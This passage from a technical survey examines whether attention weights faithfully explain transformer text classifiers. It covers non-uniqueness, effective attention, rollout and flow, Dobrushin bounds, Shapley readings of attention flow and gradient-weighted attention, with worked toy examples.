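Such changes exist whenever the text is long enough. Each row *d* of D has *n* unknown entries, one per token, and must satisfy one equation for each column of V. In BERT-base, value vectors have 64 dimensions, so V has 64 columns. A text of more than 64 tokens therefore gives more unknowns than equations, so nonzero solutions exist, and the solution space has at least *n* − 64 dimensions. For a text of 128 tokens, that is at least 64 dimensions for every row in every head.

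Attention weights must also sum to one and cannot be negative. To preserve the sum, the entries of *d* must add up to zero. This is one more equation, so BERT-base needs at least 66 tokens before the argument guarantees a solution. To keep the weights non-negative, one can shrink the change. The softmax makes every weight $a_j$ strictly positive, so the row $a + \lambda d$ is valid for any positive step λ up to

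$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{j:\, d_j < 0} \frac{a_j}{|d_j|}$$

There are then infinitely many valid alternatives, but they may all be close to the original. If *d* takes weight from a token that has almost none, the permitted step is tiny. The step is especially limited when one token has nearly all the weight in a row.

In the familiar row, the attention weights are 0.2 on [CLS], 0.2 on "not" and 0.6 on "good". If the value vectors have one dimension, with values 3, 1 and 2 in that order, the output is 0.6 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 2. The value of "good" is halfway between the other two, so moving 0.4 from "good" and splitting it equally between [CLS] and "not" leaves the output unchanged. The new weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the output is 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2. When [CLS] is dropped and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the score of "not" rises from 0.25 to 0.67, which reverses the ranking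 of the two words. Because weights cannot be negative, the shift can go no further than 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in this direction and 0, 0 and 1 in the other.

A version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here. The model computes its weights from queries and keys, so it may be unable to produce a given alternative set of weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) makes this criticism of Brunner and colleagues, who left out the step that generates the weights. When the analysis includes that step and its softmax, whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the size of the key vectors.

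Brunner and colleagues' proof also gives no guarantee for short texts, such as the SST sentences in Jain and Wallace's data, which average only 19 words. Jain and Wallace used a hidden size of 128, so different weights on 19 hidden states will normally produce a different mixed vector. Their alternative heat maps must therefore be possible because the output layer reduces the whole vector to one number, and many vectors give the same number. An encoder's classification layer likewise reduces the [CLS] vector to one logit per class, so different attention weights can give the same prediction even for short texts.

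### Attempts to restore unique weights

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention matrix that cannot affect the head's output. They project each row onto the space of solutions to *d*V = 0 and subtract the result. The remainder, which they call effective attention, gives the same output as the original weights and is the same for all attention weights that produce that output.

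Effective attention equals raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, provided the value vectors are linearly independent, and diverges from it as texts get longer. On the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues used, the peak in attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared when effective attention replaced raw attention. This fits the earlier evidence that attention to [SEP] has almost no effect, since a token with a value vector of zero gets an effective attention of zero.

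Effective weights need not sum to one and can be negative, which makes them awkward to show as a heat map. In the small example they are about 0.43 for [CLS], 0.14 for "not" and 0.29 for "good".

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) object that such numbers are hard to interpret. Their version, efficient attention, removes only changes that also keep the row's sum at one. They argue that the result is always a proper set of attention weights and is unique for a given output, so it is suitable for explaining that output.

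The claim about the sum is correct, but the weights can be negative. For the earlier values 3, 1 and 2, with attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, efficient attention is about 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33. These numbers sum to one and preserve the output of 2.97, but −0.15 cannot be read as a share. The proof that negative weights cannot occur must therefore contain an error.

Naim and Asher's experiments use Wiegreffe and Pinter's recurrent set-up rather than an encoder. They report that efficient attention gives practically the same predictions as the original weights, and that the original and adversarial weights have nearly the same efficient attention. This cannot be a general answer to Jain and Wallace, because it does not hold for short texts. With 19 words and hidden states of 128 numbers, the projection normally removes nothing, so two different heat maps stay different. Naim and Asher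 also replaced A with 1 − A and saw the predictions change. But the rows of 1 − A sum to *n* − 1, far outside anything the model would encounter, so the change is weak evidence that the weights explain ordinary predictions.

Their more general argument is better. They expect an explanation to support statements of the form "had this been different, the prediction would have been different", and attention weights don't support such statements if one can change them without changing the prediction. They add that this may be harmless in text classification, because several passages of a review may each be enough to determine the label.

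### What gradients and word removal take into account

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* replaces experiments with formulas, for a classifier simple enough to allow them. It has one attention layer, no residual connection and no feed-forward step. With one head, its score is $f = \sum_t \alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t$, where *w* holds the weights of the output layer and $\alpha_t$ is the attention from [CLS] to token *t*. The gradient with respect to the token's input vector $e_t$ is exactly

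$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top w + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\; w \cdot \Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big)\, W_k^\top q$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, *q* is the [CLS] query and *d* is the length of a key. The left-hand term covers what the token passes on. The other covers how much attention it attracts, and it vanishes when the token's value vector matches the weighted average. Both contain $\alpha_t$, which explains why gradients and attention correlate to some extent. But both also contain *w*, which attention weights ignore.

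The same analysis covers LIME, a method that replaces random words with an "unknown" token and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts without repeated words, a word's LIME score is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, w \cdot (\alpha_t v_t - \alpha'_t v'_t)$$

where the primes mark the unknown token in the same position. If $w \cdot v_t = 0$, the token adds nothing to the class score, however much attention it gets. If $w \cdot v_t$ is negative, the token counts against the class. In one sentiment example, both the average and the maximum over heads ranked "popular" first, while the gradient methods and LIME did not. LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input also marked "questionable" as negative.

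These formulas prove that attention weights omit something even in the most favourable case, a model with one layer and no residual connection. They don't establish whether gradients or LIME are accurate for a twelve-layer encoder, where approximation errors may accumulate.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why researchers use attention to explain predictions. Most of the papers they reviewed aimed to find which input words mattered to a prediction, and the implied user was a model developer who needed a faithful answer. Input saliency methods, such as gradients, relevance propagation and leave-one-out, were designed to do this. They typically take into account the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. A gradient requires only one backward pass, so convenience is a weak reason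 to use attention instead. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

Their argument is convincing for that goal and that user, but it doesn't show that any particular saliency method is reliable. They don't endorse one, and they acknowledge that some give unintuitive results and that deleting words can create texts unlike any in the training data. They also accept that attention may suit other purposes, such as helping people finish a task faster. A further weakness of using attention to check a model is that developers can train the model so that its attention looks innocuous while its predictions still depend on words that receive little attention.

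### What each side establishes

Critics have shown that a large attention weight is not sufficient evidence that a word mattered. In recurrent models, the strongest support comes from Serrano and Smith's experiments, which removed attention weights. For encoders, the non-uniqueness proof shows that in long texts, attention weights alone, without the value vectors, don't determine what each word contributes to a head's output. These results don't show that attention is arbitrary, and "attention is not explanation" is too strong as a general claim.

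Defenders of attention-based explanations have shown that learned weights usually carry information about which words are predictive, and that an alternative heat map is weak evidence against them unless the model could have produced it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that the dispute depends on what one wants from an explanation. Someone who wants only a plausible explanation need not worry about alternatives, but has to ask people whether it is plausible, which neither Wiegreffe and Pinter nor Jain and Wallace did. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results are a reason to test whether attention is faithful on each model and dataset, rather than assume it is.

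*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses a classifier to predict which laws apply to a court case. Following Wiegreffe and Pinter, it treats attention over sentences as a useful explanation, but it also removes the most attended sentences to see whether the predictions change.

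## Following attention through the layers: rollout and flow

Last-layer attention weights are hard to trace back to words because the vectors they apply to already mix information from several words, as the vector for "good" in "not good" showed. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, saw a related effect in a six-layer encoder they trained. Above layer three, the weights from [CLS] were almost uniform in every sentence they show. They suggest the vectors there may all carry similar information.

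Attention rollout and attention flow both follow the attention weights down through every layer to the input tokens. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path from [CLS] to a token and adds the products. Flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could pass from [CLS] to the token.

### Multiplying the layers

Both methods have to allow for the residual connection, which adds a token's old vector to the output of the attention step. Let X hold the tokens' vectors, one per row, and suppose that a layer did nothing except mix them with an attention matrix A. Its output would be X + AX = (I + A)X, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of I + A sum to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them to get proportions again:

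$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I$$

Here $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the attention matrix of layer ℓ, averaged over its heads. Each position now takes half of its content from itself before attention adds anything. Rollout is the product of these matrices, with the last layer on the left:

$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)}\,\tilde{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(1)}$$

The attribution is the [CLS] row of R. It sums to one, because each factor has rows that sum to one.

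For "not good", the adjusted matrices are as follows.

| Layer | Position | Share from [CLS] | Share from "not" | Share from "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [CLS] | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | "not" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 1 | "good" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 2 | [CLS] | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | "not" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | "good" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Three paths lead from [CLS] at the top to the word "not" at the bottom. The path through the [CLS] position contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, the one through "not" 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the one through "good" 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, for a total of 0.245. The same sum for "good" is 0.18 + 0.015 + 0.18 = 0.375, and the remaining 0.38 goes to [CLS]. After dropping [CLS] and rescaling, we get 0.40 for "not" and 0.60 for "good", compared with 0.25 and 0.75 from raw attention. Rollout raises the score for "not" but still ranks "good" first.

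That ranking depends on the assumed half. Multiplying the plain attention matrices, with no residual term, gives 0.58 for "not" and 0.30 for "good". More generally, if every layer keeps a share *r* of the old vector, the scores are

$$\text{not: } 0.4\,r(1-r) + 0.58\,(1-r)^2 \qquad \text{good: } 1.2\,r(1-r) + 0.30\,(1-r)^2$$

"Not" and "good" tie when *r* is about 0.26, with "not" ranking first at lower values and "good" at higher ones. The attention weights don't show which side of 0.26 a real layer is on, because the true share depends on the vectors that the layer adds together. Measuring that share requires information that rollout doesn't use.

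### The order of multiplication

The order of the factors in the matrix product matters. Mistakenly putting layer 1 on the left gives the [CLS] row of the example 0.19 for "not" and 0.41 for "good", instead of 0.245 and 0.375. Both rows sum to one and look plausible as heat maps, so the mistake is easy to miss.

Reversing the order is still a serious mistake. The reversed product starts from the [CLS] row of layer 1, so it ignores that layer's other rows, including the one in which "good" gives 70% of its attention to "not". That row was the reason for tracing the weights through the layers. The reversed product also uses the last layer's rows for "not" and "good", although the classifier discards the vectors those rows update. One way to check an implementation is to change a row other than [CLS] in the last layer's matrix and recompute the scores, which should not change.

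Published formulas are a poor guide here. Chefer and colleagues write rollout as $\hat{A}^{(1)} \cdot \hat{A}^{(2)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(B)}$ for a model with *B* blocks. They number the network's layers from the output back to the input, and if the blocks follow the same convention, the formula is right. Anyone who counts from the input, as most software does, will read it as the reversed order. (Their factors are I + A without the halving. In a twelve-layer model this multiplies every score by 4,096 and leaves the ranking alone.)

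In their study of biased news sentences, Chen and colleagues number the layers from the input, with *L* as the final layer. But they print the product in reverse order, as $\tilde{A}^{(1)}\tilde{A}^{(2)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(L)}$, and take its [CLS] row. This may just be a misprint, since the paper doesn't show what the code did. If the code followed the formula, the paper's rollout results come from a calculation other than rollout.

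### Attention as pipe capacity

Attention flow takes the same adjusted matrices and treats them as a network of pipes. Each entry is the capacity of the pipe between a position in one layer and a position in the layer below. For each input token, a maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest flow that can travel from [CLS] at the top to that token at the bottom. No pipe may carry more than its capacity, and every position in between must pass on exactly what it receives.

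A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the path from [CLS] to "not" through the [CLS] position carries min(0.6, 0.1) = 0.1, the path through "not" carries min(0.1, 0.8) = 0.1, and the path through "good" carries min(0.3, 0.35) = 0.3. The flow to "not" is the sum of these, 0.5, and the same calculation for "good" gives 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7. Adding up the paths works here because no two share a pipe. In a deeper network, paths share pipes, and the algorithm has to divide each shared pipe's capacity between them.

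Flow scores need not sum to one, because the algorithm computes each token's flow separately, with the network's full capacity available. A token's flow is never lower than its rollout score, because sending the rollout amounts along the same paths is one permitted way of routing the flow. The gap can be large in deep models. A single path through twelve layers with a weight of 0.5 at each layer contributes 0.0002 in rollout and 0.5 in flow. Abnar and Zuidema found that flow spreads its scores over a set of heavily attended tokens, while rollout concentrates them on fewer. Flow is no less sensitive to the residual term than rollout. Without that term, the example gives 1.0 for "not" and 0.6 for "good", so the order flips again.

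Flow takes far more computation than rollout. For a model with *d* layers and *n* tokens, Abnar and Zuidema say that rollout takes on the order of *d* · *n*² steps and flow *d*² · *n*⁴. With twelve layers and 128 tokens, that is about 200,000 against 39 billion. These are growth rates, not running times. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 16. The figure for rollout is correct if one carries only the [CLS] row down through the layers. Multiplying the full matrices by the ordinary method takes on the order of *n*³ steps per layer. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments because it was too slow.

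*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) suggests shrinking the network by skipping or averaging neighbouring layers, or by merging word pieces such as "predict" and "ed" into one node. Averaging layers saves time but discards some of the routing that flow is supposed to trace.

### How well the scores agree with other measures

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods mainly on a grammatical task. Their six-layer encoder reads the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts with 96% accuracy whether the verb will be singular or plural. The task is suitable because the word that should matter is known in advance. In this example it is "key", which determines the answer, while "cabinets" is a distraction.

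They compared the attention scores with two other measures on 2,000 sentences. One, blank-out, replaces one token at a time with an "unknown" token and records the change in the probability of the correct class. The other is the gradient with respect to the input. They also ran a small test on DistilBERT, a reduced version of BERT, fine-tuned for film-review sentiment. This test used 100 sentences and compared the attention scores only with gradients. Each cell in the table gives a mean Spearman rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

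| Model and comparison | Raw attention, layer 1 | Raw attention, last layer | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, blank-out | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT sentiment, gradients | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, rollout and flow agree with blank-out much better than last-layer attention does, which supports the argument about mixed vectors. But raw attention from the first layer does about as well as either method, at 0.69, and requires no multiplication, so the gain comes from comparing them with a poorly chosen layer. Rollout still has the advantage of removing that choice, since nobody knows in advance which layer to read.

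The correlations also depend to a surprising degree on where the special token [CLS] ranks. In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only in the residual term, which halves every weight in the [CLS] row and then adds 0.5 to the weight of [CLS] on itself. The order of all the other tokens stays the same, yet the correlation with blank-out drops from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout. The higher rank of [CLS] must account for the whole drop.

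The DistilBERT row is the relevant one for text classification. All its correlations are close to zero, and Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that they are very low. The correlations for individual sentences vary by about 0.2 around the mean, so with 100 sentences each mean is uncertain by about 0.02, and the advantage of 0.04 or 0.05 over last-layer attention is barely distinguishable from noise. Agreement with gradients is not in itself a test of faithfulness, but these results give no evidence that the success on verb number carries over to sentiment.

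Their examples are mixed too. For "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun, the model correctly predicts a singular verb, and both methods give high scores to the subject "article" and the distracting noun "systems". In a sentence that the model got wrong, both methods highlight a plural noun that is not the missing verb's subject, which would explain the error. They also masked a pronoun in two sentences and asked a pre-trained BERT to fill the gap with "his" or "her". In both sentences, flow pointed to the person who matched BERT's choice, while rollout did so in one.

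### What the two methods leave out

Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods rest on many simplifying assumptions. These include giving the residual connection a half share and averaging over heads. Because rollout multiplies these averages across layers, it gives equal weight to every possible sequence of heads, one from each layer. BERT-base has 12¹², or about 8.9 trillion, such sequences. Metzger and colleagues allow running flow on single heads but advise caution, because each layer combines its heads' outputs, so a head can use information from any head in the layers below.

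Both methods also ignore the value vectors, so a token that passes on almost nothing still gets full credit for the attention it receives. The problem is particularly serious for [SEP], which in BERT attends almost entirely to [SEP] tokens, so once a path in rollout reaches it, most of the path's weight stays there all the way to the input. Abnar and Zuidema propose building the graph from Brunner and colleagues' effective attention instead, but effective weights can be negative, and the edges in a flow network cannot have negative capacities.

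Neither calculation includes the feed-forward steps. These process each token separately, so they open no new paths between tokens, but they can strengthen or erase what a token's vector contains about a word. Both calculations also omit the classification layer. As Chefer and colleagues point out, rollout gives the same result whichever class one wants to explain. It also adds up words that support the class and words that oppose it without distinguishing them, which can give a high score to a position where the two should have cancelled. Flow has both of these problems too.

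### Why deep products lose track of [CLS]

Another difficulty with rollout is that each additional layer makes the rows of the product more alike. Row *i* of a product PQ is an average of the rows of Q, weighted by row *i* of P, and these averages differ less than the rows of Q themselves do. If the rows become identical, the [CLS] row gives the same heat map as any other token's row.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analyse this with the Dobrushin coefficient, a standard tool for products of matrices whose rows sum to one. It is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

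$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|$$

A value of 1 means that some two rows have no overlap, and a value of 0 means that all rows are the same. To see what multiplication does to it, take two rows of P and cancel the part that they have in common. What is left of each row adds up to the same amount, which is at most κ(P). The corresponding rows of PQ therefore differ by at most κ(P) times the difference between two averages of Q's rows, and two such averages can differ by no more than κ(Q). It follows that

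$$\kappa(PQ) \le \kappa(P)\,\kappa(Q)$$

In the example, the adjusted matrices have coefficients of 0.7 in layer 1 and 0.6 in layer 2, so the rollout's coefficient can be at most their product, 0.42. It is actually 0.395. Without the residual term, the rows are almost the same after two layers, with 0.12, 0.58 and 0.30 for [CLS] and 0.12, 0.56 and 0.32 for the other two positions. The residual term considerably slows the loss of differences between rows because it gives each row a large entry at its own position.

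For one layer of rollout, Biccari and colleagues use the bound

$$\kappa\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(I + A)\big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \kappa(A)\big)$$

Multiplying the coefficients of the layers then gives an upper bound on the coefficient of the whole rollout. If every attention matrix had a coefficient of 0.6, each layer would contribute a factor of at most 0.8, and twelve layers would bring the coefficient down to 0.07 or less. As Biccari and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that every deep rollout collapses. The softmax guarantees that κ(A) is below 1 in each layer, but κ(A) could approach 1 so quickly from layer to layer that the product doesn't tend to zero. They also show that the coefficient of a single factor is at least 0.496 for 128 tokens, so one layer cannot reduce the differences by much more than half.

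Their measurements come from models that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. The rollout coefficient, averaged over the test data, was 0.17 with three layers, 0.00076 with eleven and 0.0000015 with twenty. Prediction accuracy hardly changed with depth.

Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, worked out when the one-layer bound is exact. In at least one of the pairs of tokens whose attention rows differ most, each token must attend to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Layer 2 of the example meets this condition, but layer 1 does not. The rows that differ most in layer 1 are those of [CLS] and "good", and [CLS] gives "good" a weight of 0.6 while "good" gives itself only 0.2. The bound for layer 1 is therefore 0.75, slightly above the true value of 0.7.

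Rola tested the condition on 512 passages of Wikipedia text. For word tokens alone, it held in 99.7% of passage-and-layer pairs in RoBERTa and in every pair in DistilBERT. With special tokens included, the rates fell to 90% and 97%. This fits the earlier evidence about attention sinks, since a token can easily attend more to a sink than to itself.

An exact bound for each layer still gives a loose bound for the product. In three sizes of DINOv2, an image encoder, the bound on the averaged rollout was five to thirty times too large, even though nearly every factor in it was exact. A rollout can therefore be much closer to collapse than the bound suggests. In the largest model, which has 24 layers, the measured coefficient was 0.0022. This would make the vectors for different parts of an image practically interchangeable if rollout described the model correctly, but the model's features work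 well for labelling individual pixels, so the vectors must differ. Rola concludes that they are kept apart by something rollout omits or simplifies: the value vectors, the feed-forward steps, the normalisation and the true residual share.

The figures of 0.0022 and below describe averages over many inputs, and averaging makes rows more alike, so the rollout for a single text may have collapsed less. The coefficient is easy to compute for any text, and a rougher check is to compare the [CLS] row with the row of an unimportant word. If the two heat maps match, the scores reflect mixing throughout the network and have little to do with the vector the classifier reads. The shared row can take any shape. For example, a uniform row gives a blank heat map, while a row concentrated on one token gives a misleadingly decisive one.

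### Attention flows as Shapley values

Another line of work tries to give attention scores a better theoretical basis. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. One adds the players in some order, notes how much each raises the payoff on joining, and averages over all possible orders. With *n* players and a payoff *v*(S) for each group S, the value of player *i* is

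$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ v(S_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^{\pi}) \big]$$

where $S_i^{\pi}$ is the group that has already joined when *i* arrives in order π. The values add up to the full payoff, players who always contribute equally receive equal values, and a player who never contributes receives zero. For a classifier, the players are usually tokens and the payoff is the model's output on a text that contains only some of them.

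Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, claim these guarantees for attention flow. They treat the tokens of one layer as players and define the payoff of a group as the flow that passes through its members. They compute the maximum flow once, for the whole network. Removing a token then lowers the payoff by exactly the flow that passed through it, whichever other tokens are present, so that amount is its Shapley value. They also argue that raw attention and rollout cannot be Shapley values for any game.

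The result is trivial because of how the payoff is defined. If a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores, each member's Shapley value is its own score, wherever the scores came from. This applies to raw attention and rollout as well as to flow, so the claim that no game yields raw attention or rollout scores as Shapley values is wrong as stated. The argument for that claim assumes that a missing token's attention goes to the remaining tokens, so it excludes only games with that rule.

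Metzger and colleagues found a different problem. When the flow is recomputed for each group, tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. Suppose two tokens each connect to a third position with capacity 0.5, and that position connects onward with capacity 0.5. The total flow is then 0.5 whether one token or both are included, so each token's Shapley value is 0.25. However, a maximum-flow algorithm may send all 0.5 through one token and nothing through the other, even though the two are equivalent. Metzger and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate maximum flow for every token and defining the payoff as the sum. They describe the resulting link to Shapley values as trivial.

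Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, conclude from the same ambiguity that the 2021 attribution is not well defined. A network usually has many maximum flows, and they report that this happens often in practice. The objection applies to any method that computes one flow for all tokens together and reads off each token's part. It does not affect Abnar and Zuidema's original scores, because the largest possible flow to a single token is one number even when several routings achieve it.

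Azarkhalili and Libbrecht make the joint flow unique by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the flow in a pipe approaches zero or its full capacity:

$$-\mu \sum_e \big[ \log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e) \big]$$

Here $f_e$ is the flow in pipe *e*, $u_e$ is its capacity and μ is a small positive number. In the example with two competing tokens, the penalty makes the algorithm split the flow evenly. The penalty solves the uniqueness problem, but their proof that the results are Shapley values again defines the payoff as a sum of the finished scores. The computation takes longer as texts grow and is hard to run in parallel, although they found its running time in practice similar to that of other methods.

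Their experiments show how little the Shapley property accounts for. They use three kinds of capacity: attention weights, the positive part of the gradients of those weights, and the positive part of the product of the two. All three versions satisfy the same axioms. In removal tests on five text datasets, the version with plain attention weights did about as well as raw attention, while the product did clearly better on every dataset. The gradients must be responsible for the improvement. (Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five.)

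Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that their guarantees apply only to total flow, which they take to reflect the model's confidence, not whether its prediction is correct. For a classifier, it is doubtful that total flow reflects even confidence. If the flow starts at [CLS] and may end at any input token, the total is always exactly 1, because the edges leaving [CLS] have a combined capacity of 1 and rollout is a routing that uses all of it. The total is therefore the same for a text classified with 99% confidence and one classified with near-chance confidence. The guarantee of a zero score for tokens that contribute nothing has no practical use, since the softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero.

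Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, take the opposite approach and design games whose payoffs are computed from attention. They multiply each attention weight by the positive part of its gradient for the chosen class, then average the results over all heads and layers to get a matrix M. In their simplest game, the payoff of a group of tokens is the sum of their entries in the [CLS] row of M. They acknowledge that the Shapley values are then only a rescaled version of those entries. In tests on BERT classifiers, this game came close to SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values by masking words, but its Shapley values again divide up a quantity computed from attention and gradients.

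Their other games are less trivial, because the payoff depends on pairs of tokens. One adds $M_{ij} + M_{ji}$ for every pair in the group, and the other takes the larger of the two entries. In "not good", such a game can give the two words credit for attending to each other, which the [CLS] row alone cannot express. The version with sums can be computed quickly with a formula. The version with maxima requires evaluating all possible groups of tokens, so Eggen and colleagues computed it exactly only for texts of up to 15 tokens and sampled 100 groups for longer ones. Computing M takes a single forward and backward pass in every case, whereas SHAP has to run the model on many masked copies of the text. However, the payoff is still a proxy for the model's output, and the Shapley axioms guarantee a fair division only of that proxy.

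The same paper combines attention with concept-based explanation, which concerns a whole class instead of a single text. The existing method, TCAV, trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal vectors for examples with and without some concept, such as stripes. The direction that separates them represents the concept, and the derivative of the class logit along that direction shows whether more of the concept would raise the logit. Eggen and colleagues compute this derivative for each token and weight it by the attention from [CLS] to that token in the same layer, averaged over heads. They report the share of examples in which the weighted average is positive.

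They chose this weighting because, in their image model, information about a concept spread across the tokens in deeper layers while the attention from [CLS] became more concentrated. They tested the method only on images. On text classifiers, the method would also have the problem that rollout tries to solve, because it uses the attention of one layer at a time.

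## Weighting attention by gradients

Raw attention, rollout and flow give the same heat map for every class, so one set of scores for "not good" has to serve as the case for the negative label and for the positive one alike. Gradient-weighted attention gives each class its own map. It multiplies every attention weight by the effect that a small change in it would have on the logit of the chosen class:

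$$S_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

Here *y* is the logit and $A_{ij}$ is the weight on token *j* when one head updates token *i*. One backward pass per class gives the gradients for all heads in all layers.

### What the gradient adds

Raising $A_{ij}$ by a small amount ε adds $\varepsilon v_j$ to the head's output for token *i*, $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to $o_i$, the logit changes by about $\varepsilon\, g_i \cdot v_j$. Therefore

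$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

*FlashAttention* (2022), which introduced a faster way to compute attention, derives the same identity for the loss that a model minimises in training.

The score $A_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j)$ depends on the value vector, which raw attention leaves out. A token such as [SEP] with a very small value vector gets a low score even if it receives most of the attention. The score also depends on the class, through $g_i$, and is negative when the value vector pushes the logit down. The classifier uses only the [CLS] vector from the last layer, so in that layer $g_i$ is zero for every other token and the [CLS] row does not have to be selected by hand.

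In a classifier with one attention layer and a linear output, a token's score equals the amount the token adds to the logit. The score only approximates this amount in an encoder, because the layers and steps above the attention head are not linear.

Gradients don't make attention weights unique. In the earlier example with values of 3, 1 and 2, weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 gave the same output as weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With a gradient of 1 at the output, the first set gives scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 1.2, and the second gives 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Both sets of scores add up to 2, but they rank the tokens differently.

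### Two maps for "not good"

Suppose that the last layer of the toy classifier has the following gradients, which are made up like the rest of the example.

| Token | Weight | Gradient, negative class | Score, negative class | Gradient, positive class | Score, positive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| "not" | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| "good" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.90 |

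"Not" now ranks first for the negative class, although it gets only a third as much attention as "good". For the positive class, "good" ranks first and "not" counts against the label.

"Good" has a positive score for both classes because a word can raise both logits. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. The scores are linear in the logit, so subtracting a word's score for the positive class from its score for the negative class gives its score for that difference, which is 0.60 for "not" and −0.60 for "good". These are the relevant scores for explaining why the classifier chose negative over positive. They show that "good" counted against the decision, which the map for the negative logit alone does not show.

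When Serrano and Smith removed items in order of this product, the decision often changed slightly sooner than when they ordered items by the gradient alone. Chen and colleagues compute the product for the last layer's [CLS] row in their news classifiers.

With several heads, each head's attention weight has to be multiplied by its gradient before averaging across heads. Suppose one head gives a token a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 0.1, and another gives it a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 2.0. The average of the two products is 0.14. Multiplying the average weight by the average gradient gives 0.47, which is higher because it combines the large weight from one head with the large gradient from the other.

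### Adding up all heads and layers

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, apply the idea to every head of a fine-tuned BERT. They replace negative gradients with zero, multiply by the attention weights, and average over the layers, the heads and the tokens that do the attending:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{LHN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}^{(l,h)}\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}^{(l,h)}}\right)$$

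For BERT-base and a text of 128 tokens, each score is the average of 18,432 products. A token scores highly if it receives a lot of attention and increasing that attention would raise the logit.

The paper describes attention matrices in which each row stands for a token that receives attention. A programmer who copies its sum into code where rows stand for the attending tokens will measure the attention each token gives instead of the attention it receives. In the last layer, for instance, the whole score would go to [CLS].

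Barkan and colleagues explain the logit of the correct class. When the classifier is wrong, this differs from the class it predicted, so a user who wants to understand the mistake should explain the predicted class as well.

They discard negative gradients for a practical reason. In BERT, they found many near-zero attention weights with negative gradients, and the sum of the resulting negative products outweighed the few substantial positive ones. To check this, they kept only the top-ranked 20% of tokens (30% for IMDb), masked the rest and measured the classifier's F1 score. AGNews contains news articles on four topics, and MultiRC contains reading-comprehension questions.

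| Score that ranks the tokens | SST | AGNews | IMDb | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.801 | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Attention × gradient, signs kept | 0.810 | 0.778 | 0.743 | 0.636 |
| Positive gradients without attention | 0.819 | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.657 |
| Attention × positive gradients | 0.823 | 0.921 | 0.949 | 0.662 |

Discarding negative gradients improved F1 by 0.206 on IMDb and 0.143 on AGNews, but by only 0.013 on the short sentences of SST. Using the attention weights as well added only 0.003 to 0.010, so most of the method's benefit comes from the gradients.

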